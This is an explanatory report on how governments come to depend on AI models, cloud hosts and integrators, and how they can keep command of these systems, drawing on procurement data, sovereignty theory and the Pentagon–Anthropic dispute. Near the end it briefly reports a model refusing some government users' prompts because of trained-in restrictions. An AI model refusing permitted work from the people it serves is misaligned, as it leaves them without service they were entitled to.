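# How states can audit, contest and suspend the AI systems they depend on

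## How states come to depend on AI systems

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, answer telephone calls, process benefit claims, watch their networks for intruders and analyse intelligence. They rarely build these systems alone. One company usually develops the AI, another often fits it to the agency's work, and a cloud company often owns the computers on which it runs. Each company keeps some power over the system after the government comes to rely on it. A state stays in control of such a system if it can find out what the system does on its behalf, change it, and stop using it without unacceptable expense or disruption. Its ability to do these things depends a good deal on what those companies can do.

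### Models, weights and updates

A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a claim form, into an output, such as a summary. Programmers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. Training sets the values of a great many numbers inside the model, called its *weights* or parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how governments control access to advanced AI. An official who looked at the weights would learn almost nothing about how the model will treat a particular claim, so in practice people find out by trying it.

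Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a *hosted model* are kept on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use the model over a network. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, while the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic are hosted. A cloud company can also host an open-weight model for a customer who has no suitable machines. That customer still relies on the host every day, but can leave more easily because the same model can be run elsewhere.

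A developer cannot switch off a copy of a model that a ministry already holds, but it can decline to release the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states which treat Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its mind. The ministry also has to pay for machines and staff, though for some services the cost need not be prohibitive. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes experimental public services that ran on the operator's own premises with modest computing power and money. This is better evidence about services of that size than about running the largest models for a whole government.

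An *update* is any change to the system once it is in use. The supplier may replace the weights, tighten a filter, or reword the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. A hosted model runs on someone else's computers, so officials may first notice an update when the model's summaries read differently. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that a state can lose control even of a model it controlled at the start, because successive updates, retraining on users' feedback and links to outside services gradually shift the model's behaviour. Some buyers therefore ask for *version pinning*, the right to keep a fixed version until they agree to a change.

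### One request, from the official's screen and back

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim and clicks a button marked "summarise".

The button belongs to an application from a software *integrator*, a company that builds tools around somebody else's model. The application checks that the caseworker may see the file, fetches the claimant's earlier records, and combines them with a written instruction, perhaps to list the medical conditions and any missing documents. It sends all this to a data centre, where the cloud company's systems check the account and pass the request to the machines that hold the model. A filter may screen the text first. The model then generates a summary, which a second filter may screen before it returns to the application. The application stores a record and adds a priority flag. After a few seconds, the caseworker sees the one-paragraph summary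 and the flag, shown as a coloured label.

A single military AI tool can also involve several companies. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, partnered in late 2024 with Palantir, a data-analysis company, to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence users on Amazon's cloud.

Any of the following can alter the caseworker's summary or prevent it from arriving:

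| Party | What it can change | How it can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| Using state | Settings, permissions, the data it sends | Switches the tool off, ends the contract, bans the supplier |
| Integrator | The instruction, the records fetched, the rule behind the flag | Withdraws the application or loses its own access to the model |
| Cloud company | Machines, capacity, connections | Suspends the account or suffers an outage |
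| Supplier of the model | Weights, filters, rules on permitted use | Retires the model, refuses a customer, goes out of business |
| Supplier's home government | The conditions on which the supplier may sell | Forbids supply, or requires a licence for it |
| Courts | The terms on which the others may act | Order a halt, or lift one |

Of the parties in the table, an agency may have a contract only with the integrator. Even a good contract gives little protection against the supplier's home government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when a US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the law required the withdrawal and the supplier had no fault to fix. They also mention that the leading developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, and that a fall in market confidence could close some of their services or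 put them under new owners.

When an American agency uses an American model, the model's home government is the agency's own, but the agency is still not in control. The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services reported most of the federal government's uses of Anthropic's Claude in 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) recounts that the administration ordered agencies across the government to stop using Anthropic's software after a quarrel between the company and the Pentagon.

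### Three questions that measure dependence

A state depends on an AI system, rather than merely using it, if losing the system would stop or badly degrade a public function before a substitute could take over. Assessing dependence requires identifying that function and estimating two lengths of time. *L* is the time from the loss of the system until the function fails or badly degrades, and *S* is the time from the loss until a substitute takes over. The state depends on the system when *L* is shorter than *S*, and *S* minus *L* is how long the function would be unavailable or badly degraded.

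The first example is a drafting assistant that a ministry's staff use to write letters and summarize reports. If it became unavailable, staff would notice within the hour, but they could still send letters, more slowly, and the ministry could switch to another company's assistant within days or weeks. Here *L* is long and *S* is short, so the ministry hardly depends on the assistant despite using it heavily. It would depend on the assistant more if it had cut staff because of the time saved.

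A benefits triage system sorts incoming claims into urgent, routine and incomplete. An office that receives 4,000 claims a day might once have had 80 people sorting them, at 50 claims each, and have kept only 20 after introducing the system. If the system stops, those 20 people can sort 1,000 claims a day, leaving 3,000 unsorted. After ten working days, 30,000 claims are waiting, some of them from people who cannot pay the rent. Connecting another model and testing it on old cases might take six weeks, and hiring and training 60 people would probably take longer. The office depends on the system because losing it does serious damage within days and replacing it takes weeks.

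Although the numbers are invented, systems of this type are real. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI uses, from tools for patient care to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). The shrinking staff is realistic too. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department said cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, that is, to have a person check or approve what the AI does (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An office without enough people to check a system's work presumably also lacks the people to do that work by hand.

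A state's dependence on a military analysis tool can change from week to week. A headquarters might use one to go through intercepted messages and imagery reports and to brief its planners. In a quiet month, losing the tool would slow reports. During an operation, the planners would feel the loss within hours because material would arrive faster than the analysts could read it. A replacement must pass security checks, run on a classified network and connect to the integrator's software, which could easily take months. *L* may therefore fall from weeks to hours while *S* stays the same, and a state that measured its dependence in peacetime would underestimate its dependence during an operation.

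The loss can also be partial. If a supplier's rules exclude one kind of targeting or surveillance work but permit nearly everything else the headquarters does, only the excluded work stops. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* calls this a new class of dependency, on "externally governed inference services" (*inference* means running a trained model) whose policies affect what the user can do.

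All three tools could run on the same model. They differ in the staff who remain, how urgent the work is and how hard the connections are to replace. A list of the AI products a government has bought would not show these differences.

### How much AI governments use

Such lists are still the best public evidence of scale. The fullest comes from the United States, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects an annual inventory. The 2025 inventory recorded 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, GovExec reported. About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

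The growth rate is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the same inventories, reports a similar total for 2025 but a rise of only 69%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,130. Some of the increase also reflects clearer instructions on what to report. Even so, use has almost certainly grown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 across 11 agencies.

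The inventory also omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not have to report, so the uses with perhaps the shortest *L* are missing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of ordinary commercial software in a single form instead of listing each one, unless a use is "high-impact". As a result, the inventory undercounts everyday drafting assistants, though these matter least for dependence.

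High-impact uses, whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action, deserve more attention. There were 445 of them in 2025, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, lists 17 AI uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its total. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the information about safeguards that OMB requires. Agencies that have not recorded how they test and monitor these systems may not have worked out how long they could manage without them.

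Contractors helped develop the system in 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies reported a developer. Systems still in development are split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings leaves open whether this means agencies are learning to build for themselves, or that they can make a prototype but then need a company to put it into service.

### How few suppliers there are

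Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each participant's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal participants that would produce it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the industry.

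| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced models, by company | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Developers of advanced models, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips, by company | about 10,000 | 1 |

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. By that standard, a government has a fair choice of model companies but very little choice of countries. An agency that replaces one American supplier with another still depends on a company whose home government is the United States. The country figure for 2026 is provisional because it is based on 23 models released up to July, but it was already 2,977 in 2023.

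The company figure for models probably makes public buyers' position look better than it is. It comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models and whose customers can switch far more easily than a ministry can. British procurement looks different. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, puts Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times those of Palantir, the next largest supplier. Local officials told the researchers that they had almost no alternatives and that suppliers were slow to respond when councils asked for features of their own.

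Amazon held 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Europe depends even more on these three companies, which held 70% of its market in mid-2025, while European providers held about 15% (Synergy Research Group, *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%*, 2025).

Akimitsu argues that, for the minerals that go into chips, the main danger of having so few suppliers is losing the supply rather than paying high prices. When the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium is a tiny share of the cost of a chip, so a higher gallium price barely matters, but the chip cannot be made without it. The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. If model fees make up 1% of its running costs, doubling the fees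 raises those costs by 1%, which the office can absorb, but if the supplier withdraws the model, 3,000 claims a day go unsorted.

### Which sovereignty is at stake

Governments usually discuss this dependence in terms of sovereignty, a word with several meanings. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) starts from four that the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished, including recognition by other states and control over what crosses the border. For AI systems in public use, three meanings are enough. The first is legal authority over a territory, which is the right to make binding rules there. The second is freedom from outside interference, so that no foreign government or company has a part in the state's decisions. The third is effective control at home, which means that public bodies can carry out what they have decided.

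A state can have legal authority over an AI system without the practical ability to control it. A parliament may have undisputed authority to require the benefits office to explain each urgent flag, but the office may be unable to comply because the integrator set the rule and the supplier changed the model last month. Companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models to governments, and Yew and colleagues worry that this lets the sellers decide what "sovereign" means. A data centre on national soil brings the data under national law, but it does not by itself enable the ministry to find out what an update changed or to switch to another model.

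Given the figures above, almost no state can be completely free from outside interference. Effective control at home is a matter of degree, and a state can have more of it without building everything itself. *Redefining Digital Sovereignty* (Chung, 2026) treats sovereignty as governance capacity, the ability to shape systems, interpret their risks and enforce oversight of them, rather than as exclusive control. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the idea more practical by focusing on whether public institutions can protect data, audit systems, keep essential services running through a disruption, change suppliers and negotiate acceptable terms. The rest of this report is about effective control at home in this practical sense.

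## What it means for a state to keep command of a system

*Command* of an AI system is a public authority's practical ability to know what the system does on its behalf, change it, and stop using it without unacceptable disruption or expense. An authority can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a ministry might know that a model misreads handwritten claims but be unable to change it, or have full rights to change it but be unable to tell whether the change helped.

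Owning a system does not guarantee command of it. A public body that owns a facility may still depend on a supplier for its software, updates and security, as Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty and how institutions learn. Nor does command require self-sufficiency. Almost no state could build everything itself, so a definition that required self-sufficiency would be useless for telling a well-prepared ministry from a helpless one.

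Legal authority is not enough either. A government may have the legal right to order a service off one company's cloud, but Tran points out that staff may first have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large amounts of data, replace the tools that check identities and monitor faults, rebuild any model adapted to the agency's work, and learn new systems. Enforcing the order before this work is done would stop the service rather than move it.

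Having a person approve each output is also not enough. An official who signs off a list of urgent claims has no say over the claims the system left off it.

### The argument for command

A minister might fairly ask why any of this matters as long as the system works. The argument has four premises:

1. A public authority answers for decisions made in its name, whoever supplied the tools.
2. It can answer for a system's part in those decisions only if it can find out what the system does, correct it and stop it.
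3. These abilities must work in the time available and at a bearable cost.
4. If another party can deny them at will, the authority has them only through that party's goodwill.

A public body that relies on a system without securely having these abilities therefore keeps its formal authority but lacks command. Such reliance is not always wrong. A ministry does not need command of a drafting assistant, for example, because it can work without one. The lack of command matters more the more a public function depends on the system.

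### Who answers for the work

Governments already answer for a great deal of work that other people do. The US federal government spends about $750 billion a year on procurement, roughly twice what it spends on its own employees (Moynihan, *Procurement, Capacity and Sovereignty*). *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026) explains that courts give inmates in privately run American prisons the same constitutional rights as inmates in public ones. It would be odd if a benefits office could avoid responsibility for refusing a claim by using a model instead of a contractor.

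Some philosophers think the state cannot properly hand over such work at all. Cordelli's *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability* sets three conditions for the legitimate use of delegated public power. The government must have validly authorised the agent, and the agent must stay within what the government authorised and act in the government's name. To act in the government's name, an agent must not act for reasons its public role excludes.

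Cordelli illustrates this with a welfare contractor called WorkOpts. Its contract with the state requires it to serve 1,200 people, including some who are hard to place, and to find jobs for 10% of the total. Its managers also owe the shareholders a profit of at least 8%. They cut the time that caseworkers spend on each person and concentrate on those who will find work easily. The company meets both targets, but nobody who is hard to place gets a job. Cordelli concludes that the managers kept to the letter of the contract but were no longer acting for the public, because they interpreted the contract according to what was profitable.

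Something similar could easily happen with software. Suppose an integrator promises a benefits office that its flag for urgent claims will be right 95% of the time, and tunes the flag on simple claims because they are the most common. The office gets the promised accuracy while people with complicated illnesses wait. It will notice the problem only if somebody checks which claims the system gets wrong, because the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

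Volokh, a legal scholar reviewing Cordelli's book on the subject, doubts that such cases count against private provision itself. Volokh argues that anyone who objects to a bad contract should imagine a "clever privatizer" drafting a better one. The new contract could set a separate target for people who are hard to place, or impose the duties that bind public agencies. Volokh thinks some contractor will accept those terms at the right price.

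That is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban private suppliers, but the argument for command requires only that the state remain responsible. Volokh's remedy also works for AI only if somebody in government can tell whether the company is keeping to the terms, and if there is a supplier whose home government leaves it free to keep them.

### Answering for what a minister cannot check

Ministers routinely answer for work they cannot check. A health minister cannot judge a heart operation, and a transport minister cannot recalculate the loads on a bridge. If the public accepts this, why should it insist that a government be able to check an AI model?

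The minister does not check the operation, but others can. Another surgeon can review the notes, a licensing body can bar the surgeon from practice, and the hospital can send tomorrow's patients to a colleague. The abilities to find out, correct and stop are spread across the institutions around the minister. The objection therefore shows that ministers need not understand neural networks, but the premise still holds for the authority as a whole.

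The objection also shows that "answering for" a decision can mean two things. It can mean taking the blame, which a minister can do for anything, even a disaster that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, or it can mean explaining what happened and putting it right. The premise is false in the first sense and very nearly true by definition in the second. A minister's resignation does not recover lost files, so the claimants affected presumably care more about getting an explanation and a remedy.

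A harder version of the objection points to contractors that governments really have lost track of. In a reply to critics of the book *The Privatized State*, also titled *The Privatized State*, Cordelli (2024) describes how this happens. The more a government outsources, the less able it is to gather basic information about performance and costs, so it gets worse at choosing contractors and enforcing contracts. Cordelli calls this the problem of control. There is also a problem of dependency, because a government that needs private companies for essential tasks cannot easily resist them, and the companies can hire away its staff with higher salaries. Citizens who rarely deal with a public official may also lose interest in how the state works, which Cordelli calls the problem of civic vigilance. Icardi's comment on the book, published under the same title, quotes its description of governments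 losing both "epistemic" and "practical" control, meaning knowledge and the power to act on it.

Governments often lack command of their contractors in prisons and welfare offices, but that is no reason to think they can do without it, there or in software. Cordelli also argues that these problems come from the scale of outsourcing, so anyone who judges each contract separately will miss them. This is probably true of AI as well. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 uses of AI. Each may be sensible on its own, but together they could take away much of the work through which officials learn to judge such systems.

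The difficulty remains when government does the work itself. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by public bureaucracies faces similar challenges to its legitimacy. If a public data team cannot explain its model, the minister is no better placed than if a company had refused to explain one.

### In time, and at a bearable cost

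The invented benefits office receives 4,000 claims a day. Suppose an update causes its system to mark 1% of them as routine when they are urgent, which affects 40 people a day. If the office audits the system once a quarter, or about every 60 working days, the error could affect 2,400 people before anyone notices. If staff re-sort 200 randomly chosen claims by hand every day, they should find about two such errors a day and would probably see a pattern within a week or two. Both methods let the office find out what the system does, but the quarterly audit comes too late for most of the people affected.

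The cost condition needs a standard, because an authority could otherwise call any cost bearable, or none. The obvious standard is the public function itself, so the cost of stopping the system is bearable if the office can still do what the law requires of it, perhaps more slowly, until a replacement is ready. Tran similarly holds that whether an alternative is feasible depends on the particular decision, the level of service required, the resources and the time. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the work are good evidence that an alternative exists. A list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate is weaker evidence.

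### Living on another's goodwill

The premise about goodwill comes from a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in someone's choice at will, or more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses it. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker can do so only because the employer allows it, so this is not what Pettit calls freedom.

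For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A company that hosts a model for a ministry could do all of them, by withdrawing the model, raising its price, or changing it without telling the ministry. Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, so a supplier can hold arbitrary power without having bad motives. He also distinguishes dependence on another's will from dependence on circumstances, so a state can meet the ideal without being self-sufficient.

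Pettit is mainly concerned with individual people, but in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016) he extends his theory to whole peoples, arguing that neither other states nor multinational corporations should dominate them. One of his examples is a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well. Its subjects still depend on its good will, because nothing obliges it to keep protecting them. According to *The Domination of States* (2016), Pettit extends the theory because he holds that whoever dominates a state also dominates its citizens. In the benefits office, claimants depend on the office, which in turn depends on the supplier.

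But every state depends on others. An electricity company could cut off a ministry, and an ally could stop sharing intelligence. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises a general version of this objection to Pettit's theory. Almost any stranger could mug a passer-by, so if capacity is enough for domination, almost everybody dominates almost everybody else. But if domination begins only when the mugger acts, the theory adds nothing to the ordinary complaint about being mugged.

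An electricity company usually cannot cut off a customer at will, because it has a legal duty to supply and a regulator watching it. An important ministry probably also has a generator. Pettit requires only enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms or concern for reputation can sometimes provide this without the law. A similar test for a ministry would be whether it could refuse a supplier's new terms, or publish a damning audit of the supplier's model, without worrying about next month's service.

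Allies often pass this test because each has something the other needs. In some alliances the smaller partner has too little to offer, so it lacks command of whatever the larger one provides. The objection therefore narrows the premise but does not defeat it. A state can share power and still keep command if something other than goodwill restrains the other party, or if the state can manage without that party.

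Commercial interest is one such restraint, because a company that cut off a paying government would lose revenue and frighten its other customers. That is probably enough in ordinary years. It is much less reliable when the company's home government orders it to stop service, or when the customer wants something the company refuses on principle, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Applying Pettit to suppliers raises another difficulty. A company that offers a ministry a new model adds an option, so it is not obvious why taking the model away should count as interference. Cordelli raises the same problem about philanthropists, who only add to what their beneficiaries can do. Cordelli concludes that the wrong lies in depending on somebody's private, discretionary and unaccountable will, whether or not any options disappear.

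In practice the two accounts usually agree about AI. Once the benefits office has cut its claim sorters from 80 to 20, it can no longer go back to sorting by hand, so losing the model would leave it worse off than if it had never bought it. Pettit's account then applies without adjustment. While the office still has its 80 sorters, Cordelli might object to a private company's part in the sorting, but the office has command because it can end the arrangement at any time.

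Competition affects legitimacy and command differently. Cordelli considers the suggestion that claimants might gain power if they could choose among twenty private assessors, and answers that having ten benefactors instead of one may help a person escape certain abuses but still leaves that person dependent on a private will. That may be right about legitimacy, but command depends mostly on being able to escape, so a second supplier is a real gain unless the same event would remove both.

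### What a state has to control, and how it loses control

A ministry also needs to know which parts of a system to control. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Peng Wei and Wesley Shu define *decision sovereignty* as a state's authoritative control over six elements of any decision that AI supports. They write about military headquarters, but the benefits office can serve as an example here too.

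| Element | What the state controls | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A summary may speed up a claim but never refuse one |
| Routing | Which model, fallback or reviewer gets a task | Claims from people in hospital go straight to a caseworker |
| Version | When to replace, upgrade or roll back a model | No new version goes live before a test on old claims |
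| Constraint | Refusals, thresholds and permitted uses | The office decides what counts as urgent |
| Audit | Logs, sources and records for review | Staff can reconstruct why a claim became routine |
| Action | Final approval | Only a caseworker can stop a payment |

Wei and Shu then describe five ways a supplier can shape the state's decisions without formal authority over them, including the following four. Policy injection means building restrictions on use into the model or the terms of service. Version drift occurs when the supplier updates the model or its filters, and even an improvement may change the kinds of errors the model makes. Withdrawal leverage comes from the supplier's ability to suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access. The possibility alone changes the bargaining between the parties, which is close to Pettit's point about unused power. Audit asymmetry means that the customer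 sees the model's behaviour only through the supplier's documents and interface, and may be unable to work out why the model refused or altered an answer.

The remaining route, normative drift through convenience, is slower. Staff get used to what the dominant model does well and adjust their expectations to match. None of the five routes requires bad intentions. A contract can at least partly address restrictions, updates, withdrawal and records, but it can't stop staff from forming habits. An office would notice that its standards had drifted only if somebody had written down what it wanted before it bought the system.

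Wei and Shu consider the phrase "human in the loop" inadequate because a person may approve every recommendation while the supplier determines which recommendations appear. They want officials to be able to reject an output without disrupting the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. They also want doubtful or serious cases to go automatically to a higher level of review, and they want no output to trigger a serious action by itself.

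One proposal for keeping command of a system is to put suppliers' models behind software that the state owns. This software would send out tasks, apply limits, keep logs and require approvals, so the state could replace one model with another. The test is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

The design is sensible, but it shifts some of the state's dependence to whoever writes and maintains its software. If that is a contractor, it may be harder to replace than the model company was. Wei and Shu also want models to deliver their outputs in a common format, which makes substitution easier, but two models can still give different judgements in the same format.

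Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the design. They withhold the inner workings of the framework on which the design rests, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets. They leave empirical tests of decision sovereignty to future work, including measures of how well a system handles a change of model.

### From a complaint to a correction

Tran starts from institutions rather than software, and uses *authoritative corrigibility* to mean an institution's capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that response. An advisory panel lacks this capacity if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. A body that considers a complaint and keeps the system may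 well have it, if it documents its reasons and can revisit the decision.

*Retained option value* is an institution's practical ability to change course after it has committed resources. It might modify the system, switch providers, return to a simpler process, or end the application while keeping the underlying service running. Tran acknowledges that spare staff, rehearsals and interchangeable parts can make a service less efficient today.

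An institution needs both people with the power and duty to act on challenges to an AI system and a workable alternative to that system, because each is of little use without the other. In one imaginary hospital, an oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. In another, changing systems would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a well-founded challenge. Adding another committee cannot make up for a missing fallback, and a single score that averaged oversight and fallback would hide the problem in both hospitals.

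Tran's review is also conceptual, although it cites many figures from the OECD, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The IMF's 2023 index of preparedness for AI, for example, gives the United States 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64. Such figures describe skills, infrastructure and policy, but they cannot show whether a French hospital could leave its supplier. Tran says that none of the national datasets in the review measures this directly.

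In the three countries, Tran also found few comparable records that followed a challenge through to a correction. This evidence is limited because Tran selected the sources for their relevance and did not keep a full record of the search. Counting cancelled contracts would not make up for the missing records, because an agency may change supplier after a budget cut, and an agency that could correct its system may never have needed to.

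Both papers are useful for working out what to measure, but neither measures how long a real agency takes to replace a model, how much worse its service becomes in the meantime, or what share of well-founded complaints lead to a correction.

### Four cases

A ministry that trains its own model and runs it in its own data centre can still lack command of it. This happens if the engineers who built the model have left and none of the remaining staff know how often it goes wrong, or for whom. The ministry can switch the model off or change it without anyone's permission, but any change would be a guess. It is still better off than a customer who knows as little about a supplier's model, because it can fix this by hiring people, without having to negotiate for access.

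A second ministry uses a foreign company's hosted model behind software that its own staff maintain. It tests each new version on 1,000 past claims before putting it to use, logs every output, and twice a year runs the office for a day on an open-weight model. It has command of its system even though it owns much less than the ministry that trained its own model. How secure that command is depends on the rehearsals. A substitute tested only on a quiet day may not cope with the busiest week of the year, and if it runs on a cloud under the same foreign government as the main model, that government could cut off both with one order.

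Suppose that a statute allows a minister to suspend the benefits system at any time. Doing so would leave 3,000 claims a day unsorted, so the minister tolerates errors that would otherwise justify suspension. The supplier can work this out and has little reason to take a threat of suspension seriously. The state has the legal power to turn the system off but does not have command of it. Tran distinguishes having a capacity from exercising it. If the office had a working fallback and the minister held back only for fear of bad headlines, the state would have command but the minister would be failing to exercise it. More staff would solve the problem of the missing fallback, but a timid minister would need to be replaced.

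Suppose an official approves 490 of the 500 recommendations that a system makes each week, and 10 of the 500 are wrong. The 98% approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 490 and reject only the 10 wrong ones. A bored reviewer who rejected 10 at random would have the same approval rate but would catch, on average, only 0.2 of the wrong ones each week (10 × 10/500), or one every five weeks. To distinguish between these reviewers, the office could include some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and count how many the official rejects. Even perfect reviewing would not be enough, because the official never sees the cases for which the system made no recommendation.

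### Control and the right to control

A state could pass all these tests and still use its command to oppress people. Command is an ability, whereas legitimacy, as Cordelli defines it, is the moral right and standing to impose certain decisions on others. Tran also insists on separating the two, because an institution can learn quickly and correct itself efficiently under an authority that nobody has justified.

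Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* reports that, according to a senior scientist on Iran's national AI platform, the designers meant it to work even if the country lost all connection to the global internet. A state should want that for continuity of service. The same design also suits a government that cut Iranians off from the global network in response to the protests that began in January 2026.

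In China and Vietnam, the rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects, whether a foreign or a domestic company developed them. Just Security describes a November 2025 experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, which found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than Gemini or ChatGPT did, and suppressed it more aggressively. A government that can get a company to build a model that withholds information in this way has considerable control over that model. Just Security also expects Thai models to reflect Thailand's restrictions on criticising the monarchy. This forecast is reasonable where developers must obey the same laws as newspapers.

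In Pettit's theory, a state can protect its people from domination by companies and by one another while dominating them itself. Even a benevolent despot dominates the people he protects. A supplier that refuses to let a government use its model for surveillance reduces that government's command of the system and may protect the people the government wanted to watch. But the supplier has no democratic mandate to do this, and those people then depend on its goodwill. They would be safer with courts and elections that could stop the surveillance whichever model the government used.

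## Who sets the limits of use: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to get Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government responded with bans that went well beyond the contract under discussion. The fullest public account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California goes through the emails, memos and social media posts.

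### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

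How much such a limit matters to command depends on how the supplier enforces it. Suppose a planner at a headquarters asks a model for something the supplier forbids. If the limit exists only in the contract, the model does the work and the headquarters has breached the contract. If the supplier trained the limit into the model, the model may refuse, possibly at a very bad moment. If the supplier has access to the running system, it can block the request or shut the service down.

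Lin found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had already deployed. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring could not change what the model did.

Training is less clear-cut. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided in the government's favor, Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one known case, the commercial model refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency was not using Claude Gov, and that Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem after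 learning of it.

### From a contract term to a ban

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

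Amodei justified the limit on autonomous weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be very grave. He justified the limit on surveillance by his worry that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem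 hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treats it as essential to them.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury and others followed. At about the same time, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

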